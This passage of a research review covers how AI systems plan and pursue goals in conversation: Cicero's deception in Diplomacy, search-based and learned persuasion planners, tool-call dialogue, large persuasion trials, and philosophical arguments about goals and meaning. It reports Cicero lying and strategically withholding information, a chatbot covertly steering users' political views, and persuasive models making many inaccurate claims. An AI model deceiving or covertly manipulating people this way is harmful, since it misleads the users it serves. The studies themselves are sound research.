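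A false promise is premeditated only if Cicero already intended something else when it sent the message. Checking this requires comparing the message with the intent stored at that moment. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents, but their measure of broken commitments compares messages with final orders, so it can't distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind. In a check, only about half of the cases it flagged were real. Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, but they recognised only 5 of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

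Cicero could also mislead people by leaving things out. Noam Brown, one of its developers, told Screenshot Media, in *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information". The filter that hides an attack from its victim is designed to do this. Whether such omissions count as deception depends on the definition, but "largely honest" describes only what Cicero said, not what it let other players believe. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses one of Cicero's reward models to help detect proposals that are probably deceptive.

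### Searching a tree of moves

Cicero needed extensive training on one game. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) introduced GDP-Zero, a planner that needs no training for a new task. It builds a tree of possible moves, using a single language model to suggest the moves, write both sides of a simulated conversation, and estimate how well the conversation is going.

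Suppose the man has just said that he doesn't know where charities' money goes. The planner has run nine simulations from this point and must choose a move to try in the tenth. Searches of this kind commonly select the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the move so far, N is how often the planner has tried it, and P is how promising the language model thought it was at the outset. The second term favours moves that the planner has tried less often. With c = 1 and some invented figures, the choice looks like this:

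| Move | P | N | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts about the charity | 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Tell a personal story | 0.3 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Ask for a donation | 0.2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The planner selects the personal story. The language model writes one, about a child whom the charity helped, and then writes the man's reply. In this simulation he says that it is a sad story, but he still doesn't know where the money goes. The planner adds the new situation to the tree, and the language model suggests which moves might come next and estimates the prospects of a donation at 0.15. The planner passes this value back up the tree. The personal story now has three results, so its average becomes

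Q = (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.35

Its total falls to about 0.59, and the next simulation tries the facts about the charity. After a fixed number of simulations, the planner chooses a move for the real conversation.

GDP-Zero lets one branch stand for several versions of the conversation because a dialogue move, such as telling a personal story, could prompt many replies, unlike a chess move, which always leads to the same position. It stores a limited number of generated exchanges at each point and reuses them to save time.

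### Rehearsing whole conversations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, replaced the tree with nested rollouts. Their planner, NRPA-GD, gives every move a weight w and chooses moves with probability

P(a) = exp(w(a)) / Σ exp(w(a′))

The planner simulates a conversation up to ten times. A success earns a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for each turn. After each attempt, the planner raises the weight of each move a in the best conversation so far by α(1 − P(a)), where P(a) is the move's current probability, and lowers the weight of every other move a′ by αP(a′). With three equally likely moves and α = 1, a single update raises the favoured move's probability from 33% to about 58%. This process is level 1 of the method. Level 2 repeats level 1 up to ten times, starting each round with weights adjusted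 to the best result so far.

In a persuasion test, a model acting as judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies to ChatGPT's 59% of the time. It preferred NRPA-GD's replies to ChatGPT's 69% of the time at level 1 and 77% at level 2. Level 1 took 239 seconds, compared with 636 for GDP-Zero, but level 2 took 1,039 seconds, too long to keep a person waiting for an answer.

NRPA-GD also succeeded in every conversation with simulated users in emotional support, language tutoring and haggling. These perfect scores suggest that the simulated users were too easy to satisfy, so they are weak evidence that the planner works well. At level 2, the tutoring conversations lasted an average of 1.03 turns, so nearly every simulated student had succeeded after the tutor's first message. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters did almost as well. In haggling, more planning made deals quicker but worse for the buyer,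 who got 52% of the way from the seller's price to the buyer's target price at level 2, compared with 64% at level 1.

The method also learns from the best simulated conversation, whereas Lewis and colleagues averaged over several. If a move works on only 20% of simulated people, ten attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time, and the planner will then favour that move. The weights also apply to a move wherever it occurs in the conversation, so an apology that helped at the beginning becomes more likely at the end too.

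In *UP-NRPA*, the same group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the simulated users less uniform by creating 300 for each task, with different personalities and decision-making styles. In persuasion and haggling, the users also resisted, for example by questioning the charity's credibility or stalling. At level 1, the planner with GPT-4o mini persuaded 97.5% of them to donate, and at level 2 it persuaded all of them. The level 1 success rate fell to 75% when the planner rehearsed with five simulated conversations instead of 20.

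However, UP-NRPA receives a description of the user and simulates conversations with a person who fits it. In these tests, the user was also a language model playing a described character, so the planner could try out replies on a close copy of the user it had to persuade. A fundraiser can't do this with a real donor. People compared some of the replies, but they only judged transcripts and were not asked to donate themselves.

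### Picking a strategy to persuade people to evacuate

Zhang and colleagues tested their planner, DiPS, on people. In their scenario, a wildfire is approaching a town, and an operator must persuade residents to leave. One resident, Bob, wants to keep working, and another, Ross, is stranded in a van with elderly passengers. At each turn, DiPS picks one of several personas instead of planning an individual remark. Each persona consists of instructions and sample dialogues showing how operators dealt with one resident. A language model then writes the message in the manner of the chosen persona.

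To choose a persona z, DiPS estimates its long-term value from the resident's recent remarks:

zₜ = the persona z with the highest Q(hₜ, z)

It learns Q from recorded conversations. The only reward is 1, given at the end if the resident agrees to leave. Q-learning passes this reward back to earlier turns, so a persona gets a high value if it tends to lead to situations from which other conversations succeeded. The version used here avoids estimating values for choices that never occur in the records, because such estimates are often far too high.

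Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with an operator that had no examples and with one that could retrieve examples from any of the recorded dialogues. The table shows the average success rate across residents.

| Who played the residents | DiPS | No examples | Examples from any dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| People | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| A revised language model | 92% | 88% | 78% |

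DiPS ranked last with simulated residents but first with people, where its lead over the operator without examples was tiny. Adding up the individual conversations gives 44 successes out of 54 for DiPS and 42 out of 54 for the operator without examples. The participants were also playing roles and faced no real fire.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers revised the simulated residents after seeing the results with people, and improved the instructions for DiPS at the same time. The revised simulation is more useful for comparing versions of the planner. Choosing personas at random succeeded 78% of the time and deliberately using the wrong one only 51%, so the choice of strategy matters, at least with simulated residents.

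### Partners, moves and words

These planners can exploit a simulated partner's errors, much as a story model can exploit a judge's biases. A planner that picks the move with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one that the simulation overrates, and considering more moves gives it more errors to exploit. This is how Lewis and colleagues' negotiator came to repeat its demands. Simulated users can still be useful for finding bugs and ruling out poor strategies. A fairer test would at least use a different language model for the test partner than for the simulated partner used in planning, and a claim about persuading people would have to be tested on human participants.

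Small sets of moves make planning practical. The eight moves of the emotional-support task allow about 33,000 sequences of five moves, while 100 moves would allow ten billion. But the planner can't choose a move that isn't on its list. For example, a man who won't give money might gladly volunteer, but a program limited to different ways of asking for money can't ask him to. Cicero can choose from far more military orders, but its intents can't represent asking a question, explaining a decision, or repairing a friendship for the sake of later turns. Its developers considered richer intents but found them harder to infer from human messages and harder to plan with.

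A planner can choose a good move that the generated text fails to carry out. In He and colleagues' system, the act "inform" specifies that the agent should answer a question, but not what the answer is, so the generator may retrieve a sentence that answers a different question. A planner that evaluates only the move won't detect this error. Cicero's filter for contradictions addresses this problem directly, but it discarded 24% of all messages and still let many contradictions through.

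In the evacuation study, Ross would leave only with a definite arrangement for his passengers. Human operators in earlier research had persuaded him in 27 of 29 conversations, while the automated operators persuaded him in 9 of 18. The comparison is loose because different people played Ross, using different methods. Zhang and colleagues found that the automated operators often wrote plausible messages without making a workable commitment, such as sending a vehicle, and did worse whenever residents made unexpected demands. DiPS persuaded Ross in only two of six conversations, fewer than either of the operators that did no planning.

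## General-purpose models pursuing goals in conversation

A general-purpose model can also pursue a goal in conversation without a separate planner. It receives the goal as an instruction, may write some private reasoning, and then chooses its conversational move and its wording together. It isn't limited to a fixed list of moves, but when it succeeds, it is harder to tell whether it planned, because there may be no record of a chosen move to inspect.

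### Utterances as tool calls

Models already pursue goals over many steps when they use tools. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a search engine, which returns its output as a tool result. A model fixing a bug might repeat a cycle of reasoning, running a test and reading the result dozens of times. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* whether this ability carries over to conversation. Their method, Tool-Mediated Interaction (TMI), needs no training. The model speaks by calling a tool named "interact" and receives the other party's reply as the tool result.

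This changes what the model can read before its next move. Let C be the text the model receives at turn t, r its reasoning, a its utterance and o the reply. In the ordinary chats that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the software discards the reasoning after each turn:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

During tool use, the software keeps it:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

Suppose a model buying a bicycle reasons that it should offer $80 and go no higher than $110, and the seller refuses the $80. In an ordinary chat, the model then sees only its offer and the refusal, so it has to work out its limit again. With TMI, it can read the limit it set earlier and use it as an explicit plan.

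Chen and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in 15,678 simulated conversations. There were four settings:

- In SOTOPIA-Hard, two characters with private goals meet in one of 14 difficult social situations. GPT-4o plays the other character and also scores the conversation.
- In emotional support, the model talks to a simulated person in distress.
- In persuasion, it asks a simulated person to give part of a $2 payment to the charity Save the Children.
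- In negotiation, it tries to buy an item from a simulated seller on Craigslist.

| Outcome | Qwen, no reasoning | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, reasoning kept in chat | Qwen, TMI | DeepSeek, reasoning | DeepSeek, TMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal (0 to 10) | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Average donation | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
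| Buyer's margin | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

TMI did best on every outcome for both models, although DeepSeek's two-cent gain in donations is no larger than the variation between repeats.

Most of TMI's benefit must come from something about the tool format other than preserving earlier reasoning, because keeping that reasoning in an ordinary chat helped only in negotiation, where it produced 0.06 of the 0.22 gain. The format may trigger goal-directed habits that models learned during tool-use training, but the experiment did not test this. Longer deliberation does not explain the benefit, since the models wrote 42% to 81.5% less reasoning per decision with TMI than in ordinary chats with reasoning.

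### What the buyer's margin measures

The margin compares the agreed price p with the buyer's target price t_b and the midpoint m between the two sides' targets:

margin = (m − p) / (m − t_b)

Suppose the buyer hopes to pay $100 and the seller hopes to get $200, so the midpoint is $150. If they agree on $120, the buyer's margin is (150 − 120) / (150 − 100), or 0.6. The margin would be 1 at $100, 0 at $150 and −0.4 at $170. A failed negotiation counts as 0, so a buyer scores higher by walking away than by paying $170. The profit score used by He and colleagues was harsher, giving −1 for no deal.

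With these targets, Qwen's rise from 0.51 to 0.73 would be worth $11 per negotiation. The improvement came from lower prices, since the share of negotiations that ended in agreement hardly changed (92% and 91%). Qwen paid its target price or less in 29% of negotiations, up from 13%.

### Low offers, refusals and exits

To see where the better prices came from, Chen and colleagues looked at assignments in which the buyer always reached a deal both with TMI and with ordinary reasoning. On an item listed at $100, Qwen opened $5.62 lower with TMI than with ordinary reasoning, then raised its offer by $3.28 more and paid $2.35 less. DeepSeek opened $1.85 lower and paid $1.56 less.

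A low opening offer prepares for later concessions, so it is a simple kind of backward planning. But the models considered bargaining room both with and without TMI in the reasoning that the researchers read. The prices they chose with TMI differed from those they chose without it, so TMI may have made them bolder rather than more far-sighted.

The gain in donations has an even simpler explanation. Each conversation ended as soon as the simulated person decided on a donation, so a small amount suggested as a start could become the final gift. For 88 of the 200 simulated people, Qwen mentioned an amount below $1 in its first message with ordinary reasoning but not with TMI. This group gave an average of $0.21 more with TMI. Averaged over all 200 people, that is about $0.09, enough to account for Qwen's whole gain of $0.08. When Qwen didn't mention a low amount with either method, TMI made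 almost no difference to donations.

Chen and colleagues also examined two of the 28 SOTOPIA roles in detail. They chose the roles where TMI's advantage was most consistent across models and comparisons, so the cases illustrate what a gain can look like but not how often it happens. In one, a buyer hopes to get an item for about $14. With TMI, the models opened below $14 in 10 of 30 conversations. In those 10, they then raised their offers or accepted higher prices, and always bought the item for $14.50 to $16. With ordinary reasoning, they opened below $14 only twice, and both negotiations ended without a deal.

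In the other role, a character invites somebody on a weekend trip and the other character refuses. Qwen responded by asking about the other character's existing plans in 9 of 15 conversations with TMI and 2 of 15 with ordinary reasoning. For DeepSeek the figures were 5 and 3. All four invitations that the models adapted to those plans failed, and the models never secured the original weekend trip with any method. But both models more often got a concrete arrangement for later travel with TMI than with ordinary reasoning (13 of 15 conversations compared with 6 for Qwen, and 9 compared with 6 for DeepSeek). By the obstacle test in section one, the models found a way to reach a similar goal but didn't reach the one they were given.

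The three emotional-support cases were also chosen from 331 based on TMI's gains. In these, the models with TMI asked a question that drew out new information in 13 of 18 conversations, and used the answer to give concrete help in 7. With ordinary reasoning, they asked such a question in 2 conversations and used the answer to give concrete help in none.

Across all the SOTOPIA episodes, Qwen left 78% of conversations with TMI and 52% without it, while DeepSeek left 74% with TMI and 42% without it. Far fewer conversations reached the turn limit with TMI. The models left both after achieving their goals and after giving up on them, so the higher rate is a sign of decisiveness but not necessarily of success.

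### How easy the simulated partners were

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, played the donors and the sellers. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) gave the same model real chatbot conversations and asked it to write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time when the chatbot had challenged their position and 8.2% of the time when it had endorsed it. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, and was affected more by whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if a judge model considered the chatbot's position correct and 49% of the time if not.

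A simulated donor like this could give in to a sound argument that would only irritate a person. However, two Claude models reacted to challenges more as people did, though they objected far more often overall.

Success at persuasion also depends on the partner's initial attitude. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o asked simulated people for donations. With a basic instruction, it persuaded 96% of those who began very keen to give and 8% of those who began firmly against it. A prompt describing 31 persuasion strategies raised these figures to 100% and 50%. A high average success rate is therefore weak evidence of persuasive ability if most of the partners were already willing. The researchers had first told the simulated people to resist, but dropped the instruction because it produced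 biased and repetitive replies.

### Trials with real listeners

In the largest trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about topics drawn from 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinion by 11.8 points. For an earlier version, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

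The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o with newer post-training instead of older | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, not significant |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
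| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |

Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after its initial next-token training. In one such method, a reward model estimated how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the listener's opinion, and the program sent the one with the highest estimate. This is a limited form of planning, because replies are chosen for their expected effect on the listener without simulating the rest of the conversation.

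Giving the model information about the listener had a small effect, which suggests that tailoring arguments to the person contributed little. The number of checkable claims mattered more, with each additional claim associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, but the claims were often wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Instructing one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds.

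### Matching the number of words

If a model persuades by saying more than a person can, a fair comparison with people has to limit how much it says. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots had a larger average effect (0.203 scale points) than a video of a human advocate (0.135). But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, several times what a person can say in a minute.

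*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (including four world champions) and professional fundraisers. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 to 5.9 points more than each group did. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

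The researchers then limited the models to the debaters' length and speed. The models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Volume therefore seems to explain why the models beat the experts, but it does not explain all of their persuasiveness, since the restricted models still shifted opinion by nearly 10 points.

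The models' advantage extended to real donations. Given a £1 bonus, people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more to Save the Children than a control group, while those who talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a later donation test found no effect from either models or fundraisers.

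Getting people to act may require different methods from changing their opinions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), 14,779 people talked to models about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best instruction, at 23.7 points, let the model choose and combine strategies during the conversation. Instructing it only to help people plan how they would act achieved 21.2 points, so the freedom to choose strategies probably did not make a large difference.

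### When the listener chooses the subject

People in these trials had agreed to talk about the model's chosen subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested covert persuasion. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single open conversation on the subject.

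The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot's instructions also allowed at most one passing mention in a relevant conversation. The trial therefore shows the weakness of occasional hints, but it did not test what a model could achieve by gradually leading people towards the subject.

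### Persuasive or well argued?

A speaker can seem persuasive to judges without winning the argument. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, arranged 192 debates about government policy among 13 computer science students and nine systems built on older models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. Crowd workers compared extracts and ranked all nine systems above every student. A separate ranking used the rules of a formal theory of argument, under which debaters lose by conceding their opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. A student came first in this ranking, and students and systems were mixed throughout. The two systems that the crowd workers ranked highest came 13th and 14th.

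This is good evidence that the two rankings measure different things, but weaker evidence that the students reasoned better. In debates between models, each model classified its own statements, and those classifications determined whether it had conceded. A model that refused to concede could therefore beat one that honestly admitted its opponent had made a good point.

### Persuading without asking

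Planning is tested most clearly when neither style nor the sheer amount of information can persuade the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with such a listener. The persuader must get the listener to choose proposal A from three policy proposals. The listener knows only some of the proposals' effects and initially prefers C. Two particular facts would make A the best choice, but a listener who learned everything would choose B.

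Suppose the listener likes fast technological development and safety. The persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, but should not mention that B also speeds up development. In one version, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the other, it has to ask, remember the answers and then choose which facts to reveal.

In games where the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% when it was shown information about the listener, while human persuaders won 22%. When it had to ask for that information, o3 won only 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%. In these games, o3 tended to reveal too much before it knew what would help. It asked fewer questions than people did (an average of 4.7, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3, compared with 2.5).

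When people played the listener, the order reversed. Even when it had to ask questions, o3 won 51% of games, while human persuaders won 34%. A model can therefore persuade people even if it fails a test that requires it to find out what the listener thinks. Human listeners may volunteer information, respond to style or make mistakes, and any of these could help a persuader without a careful plan.

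This result has limits. The program never volunteered information, which could have penalised models that rely on ordinary conversational cues. Moore and colleagues also excluded 182 of 413 games with human listeners because the listener's first choice did not fit the assigned values. Finally, o3 dates from 2025, and the questions Qwen asked after refusals suggest that newer models might do better, although Chen and colleagues did not use this kind of listener.

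### Testing for a plan directly

Another useful control would be to show each listener messages that the model wrote for somebody else on the same issue, with the same number of words. If these were as persuasive as messages written for the listener, adapting to the listener's replies would have added nothing. In the 2025 political trials, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. But the fixed message was only 200 words long, so the conversations may have been more persuasive because they contained more facts.

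The other is to edit the model's stored reasoning, which TMI makes easy. After the buyer's first offer, researchers could change its note from "go no higher than $110" to "go no higher than $130" without changing the conversation. If the later offers rose, the note would be working as a plan. If they stayed the same, the note would be having no effect, as can happen with a story model's outline.

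## Whether models have goals and communicative intentions

Even if editing the stored price limit of a model acting as a buyer changed its later offers, this would not show whether the model wanted a bargain or meant anything by "I can offer $80". Researchers have proposed measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal. Whether a model means what it writes is largely a dispute among philosophers, and experiments can settle only parts of it.

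### Predicting choices from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps people predict what the system does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares a prediction of the system's choices that assumes it chooses at random with one that assumes it pursues a particular goal, with whatever degree of skill best fits its behaviour.

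The goal is a utility U, which gives every outcome a score. For a single decision, a system that pursues U should choose option d in situation s with probability

p_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected U)

where a β further from zero means more consistent choices. If there are n options, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

E is the average over the choices the system actually makes. For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the differences.

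In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1. The best goal-based prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going toward the cheese, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random prediction, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

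The same calculation works for a clue in a mystery. Suppose that half of all requests name Mrs Vane as the murderer and half name her partner, and that readers suspect her if her coat is dry and the partner if it is wet. The goal is for readers to suspect the person named in the request. A model that chooses the right coat 80% of the time scores 0.19. A model that always makes the coat dry scores zero, because knowing the goal doesn't help to predict its choice. A model that always directs suspicion at the wrong person scores 0.69, because consistent failure also counts as evidence of goal-directedness. This makes more sense for mysteries than for the earlier example of mice, because a mystery writer may want to mislead the reader.

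Measurements of a language model's goal-directedness depend on which outcomes researchers consider. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring goal-directedness toward the model's own text would reveal little, because any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation is perfectly directed at making those choices. The outcome should be something the text affects, such as a reader's suspicion.

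Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area an agent had to reach, and its score for goal-directedness fell because more routes would have led there by chance. Similarly, convicting the named culprit is weaker evidence that a model was working toward that ending in a mystery with two suspects than in one with ten.

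### Using the abilities a model has

A low MEG score can also mean that a system is trying to reach the goal but isn't good at it. To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses abilities it has already shown:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result it should get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, even if the model does the task imperfectly.

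In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To calculate R_c, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15.0 cm, the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm. The model's GD is then 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

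Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was just part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

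The measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Training may also have taught the models to finish quickly and write short answers, which would discourage repeated measurements. The researchers could not systematically test reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

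The method could still help explain why models write mysteries without usable clues. Researchers could test separately whether a model can write a detail that incriminates a given suspect and whether it can tell whom a detail incriminates. If it can do both but rarely plants such details in a full story, it is failing to use an ability it has. Chen and colleagues' bargaining results suggest a similar gap, because the same models got better prices when they negotiated through tool calls than in ordinary chats.

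### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so every mouse scores zero on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed. They point out that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so every mouse could count as fully directed at cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues treat zero as no evidence of a goal, which is the more natural reading.

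Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. A model that convicts Mrs Vane might be aiming at her conviction, at a surprising ending, or at whatever ending a judge would score highly. Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. For example, researchers could ask for a story in which her guilt would surprise nobody and see whether the model still convicts her. But there will always be more precise descriptions that fit the results so far.

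MacDermott and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to conversation, because it treats everything around the agent as a fixed environment. In a negotiation, for example, a buyer's best offer depends on what the seller expects, which depends on what the seller thinks the buyer will do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that including all these expectations soon makes the calculation impractical.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in many different ways. This has little bearing on the evidence for latent plans, because that evidence comes from changing one model's activations and watching its output, which doesn't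 require a pattern common to many networks.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a system fits a chosen model of it. Two researchers who agree on the goal, the options and the outcomes will calculate the same score, so it isn't arbitrary. But it cannot show which of several equally predictive goals the system has. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that Everitt and colleagues' measure could solve some of the technical problems, because it takes into account what the system can do.

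### What Grice requires of a speaker

Communicating takes more than having a goal. Suppose the partner wants the police to believe that Mrs Vane is the murderer. He could leave her glove beside the body, but this would fail if the police realised he had planted it. If he instead told them, "She did it," he would want them to realise that he was trying to convince them, and to treat his telling them as a reason to believe it.

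The philosopher Paul Grice drew on this difference in 1957 to explain what it is for a speaker to mean something. On the usual reading, a speaker with a communicative intention intends three things:

1. The audience will respond in some way, such as by forming a belief.
2. The audience will recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. This recognition will be part of the audience's reason for responding.

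The planted glove meets only the first condition. To meet all three, the speaker needs some understanding of what the audience believes, including what it believes about the speaker's intentions. Cohen and Perrault's planner included a simple version of this, in which the effect of a request was that the hearer believed the speaker wanted something done.

Much goal-directed writing does not require communicative intentions. A rhyme can work without an audience, and a reader can feel suspense without realising that somebody is trying to create it. A model could therefore pass all four tests in section one without communicating anything in Grice's sense. It could even persuade people without representing what they thought of its messages, if it had learned which messages tend to be followed by agreement.

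Philosophers also distinguish what a speaker means from what a sentence means. If Mrs Vane says "I walked from the ferry" in her sleep, she doesn't mean anything by it, but the sentence still seems to mean that she walked from the ferry.

### Can a model learn meaning from text?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) summarises their argument as the claim that a model trained only on text cannot intend to refer to bats or briefcases because it has no causal contact with them.

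One reply is that people can also refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who knows only Aristotle's name can still ask who he was, because other people have used the name to refer to him. Models likewise learn from text written by people who used words to refer to things.

Evidence of planning can't settle this disagreement. The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced the words leading up to "rabbit", but Bender and Koller could say that the feature represented only how that word relates to other words. Training on images or on the results of a model's own actions is more relevant, because their argument assumes a model that learns only from text.

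Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a different argument, which rests on two premises:

1. A speaker's words have a meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. They conclude that her intention helps determine what "bat" means here.

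The second premise is partly a claim about how models work, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, not conscious thought about meaning. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. They argue that models lack even such a connection, because the software converts the letters of "bat" into the same numbers whichever meaning is relevant.

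That is true of the numbers that enter the network, but its later layers combine them with information from the surrounding words. Lindsey and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen, also found internal representations of planned words that affected what a model wrote. This is evidence for the kind of connection that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say is missing.

They also make an argument that no such experiment can refute. A community could have a language with the same grammar as English, and texts containing the same strings of words, but in which the words mean quite different things. A model trained on those texts would have exactly the same weights as one trained on the English texts, so nothing inside the model could determine which language it was using. This is a problem only if meaning has to be determined by something inside the speaker. If a word's history helps determine its meaning,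 two identical models trained on different communities' texts could produce the same words with different meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. A reader can pretend that somebody wrote the sentence, and may learn something from it. They call this ersatz meaning. In their view, it explains why chatbots can be useful although their words mean nothing.

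### The argument from theory of mind

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and leaves open whether models have intentions. His claim is that they cannot have intentions about other people's mental states. The argument has four steps:

1. A system can't learn what causes what from statistics alone, and language models learn only statistics.
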